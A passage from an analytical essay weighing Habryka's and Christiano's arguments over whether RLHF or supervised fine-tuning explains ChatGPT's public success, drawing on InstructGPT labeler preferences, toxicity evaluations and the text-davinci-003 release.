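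Habryka's premise was wrong, because ChatGPT also had a stronger base model, supervised training and data written for conversation. Christiano added that the product was built for ordinary people instead of developers, that it was much easier to try, and that most of the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. The release of text-davinci-003 two days earlier supports him, since that model was trained with PPO and drew far less attention. The test is imperfect, because the model was out for only two days before ChatGPT and few people outside software used the API.

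The evidence on quality favors Habryka. Labelers preferred PPO to SFT nearly three-quarters of the time. Scale found the biggest gain on prompts without examples, the kind the public writes, and Kirk and colleagues found PPO's clearest advantage on complicated instructions. One participant in the discussion was unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests but thought ChatGPT far better at dialogue on the day it came out. Christiano accepted that "supervised fine-tuning is worse", but his claim was about the public's reaction, and people who see one impressive answer have no second model's answer to compare it with.

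OpenAI's test gives only limited support to Habryka's other argument, that demonstrations would have given the company too little control over offensive replies. Labelers judged continuations of 1,729 prompts, many of them toxic, and rated the SFT model the least toxic of the three 175-billion-parameter models. They also preferred it least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect its replies were very short or broken. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no better without that request, and much more toxic when asked to be toxic. RLHF had made it more obedient, which protects a company from offensive replies only if the labelers reward refusals.

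Christiano's claim depends largely on how the "good dialogues" would have been produced. Schulman's estimate supports it if people had edited the model's replies over several rounds, but not if they had written the dialogues in a single round. If an RLHF model had written them, SFT might have copied most of RLHF's benefit, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, but OpenAI would have had to train that RLHF model first.
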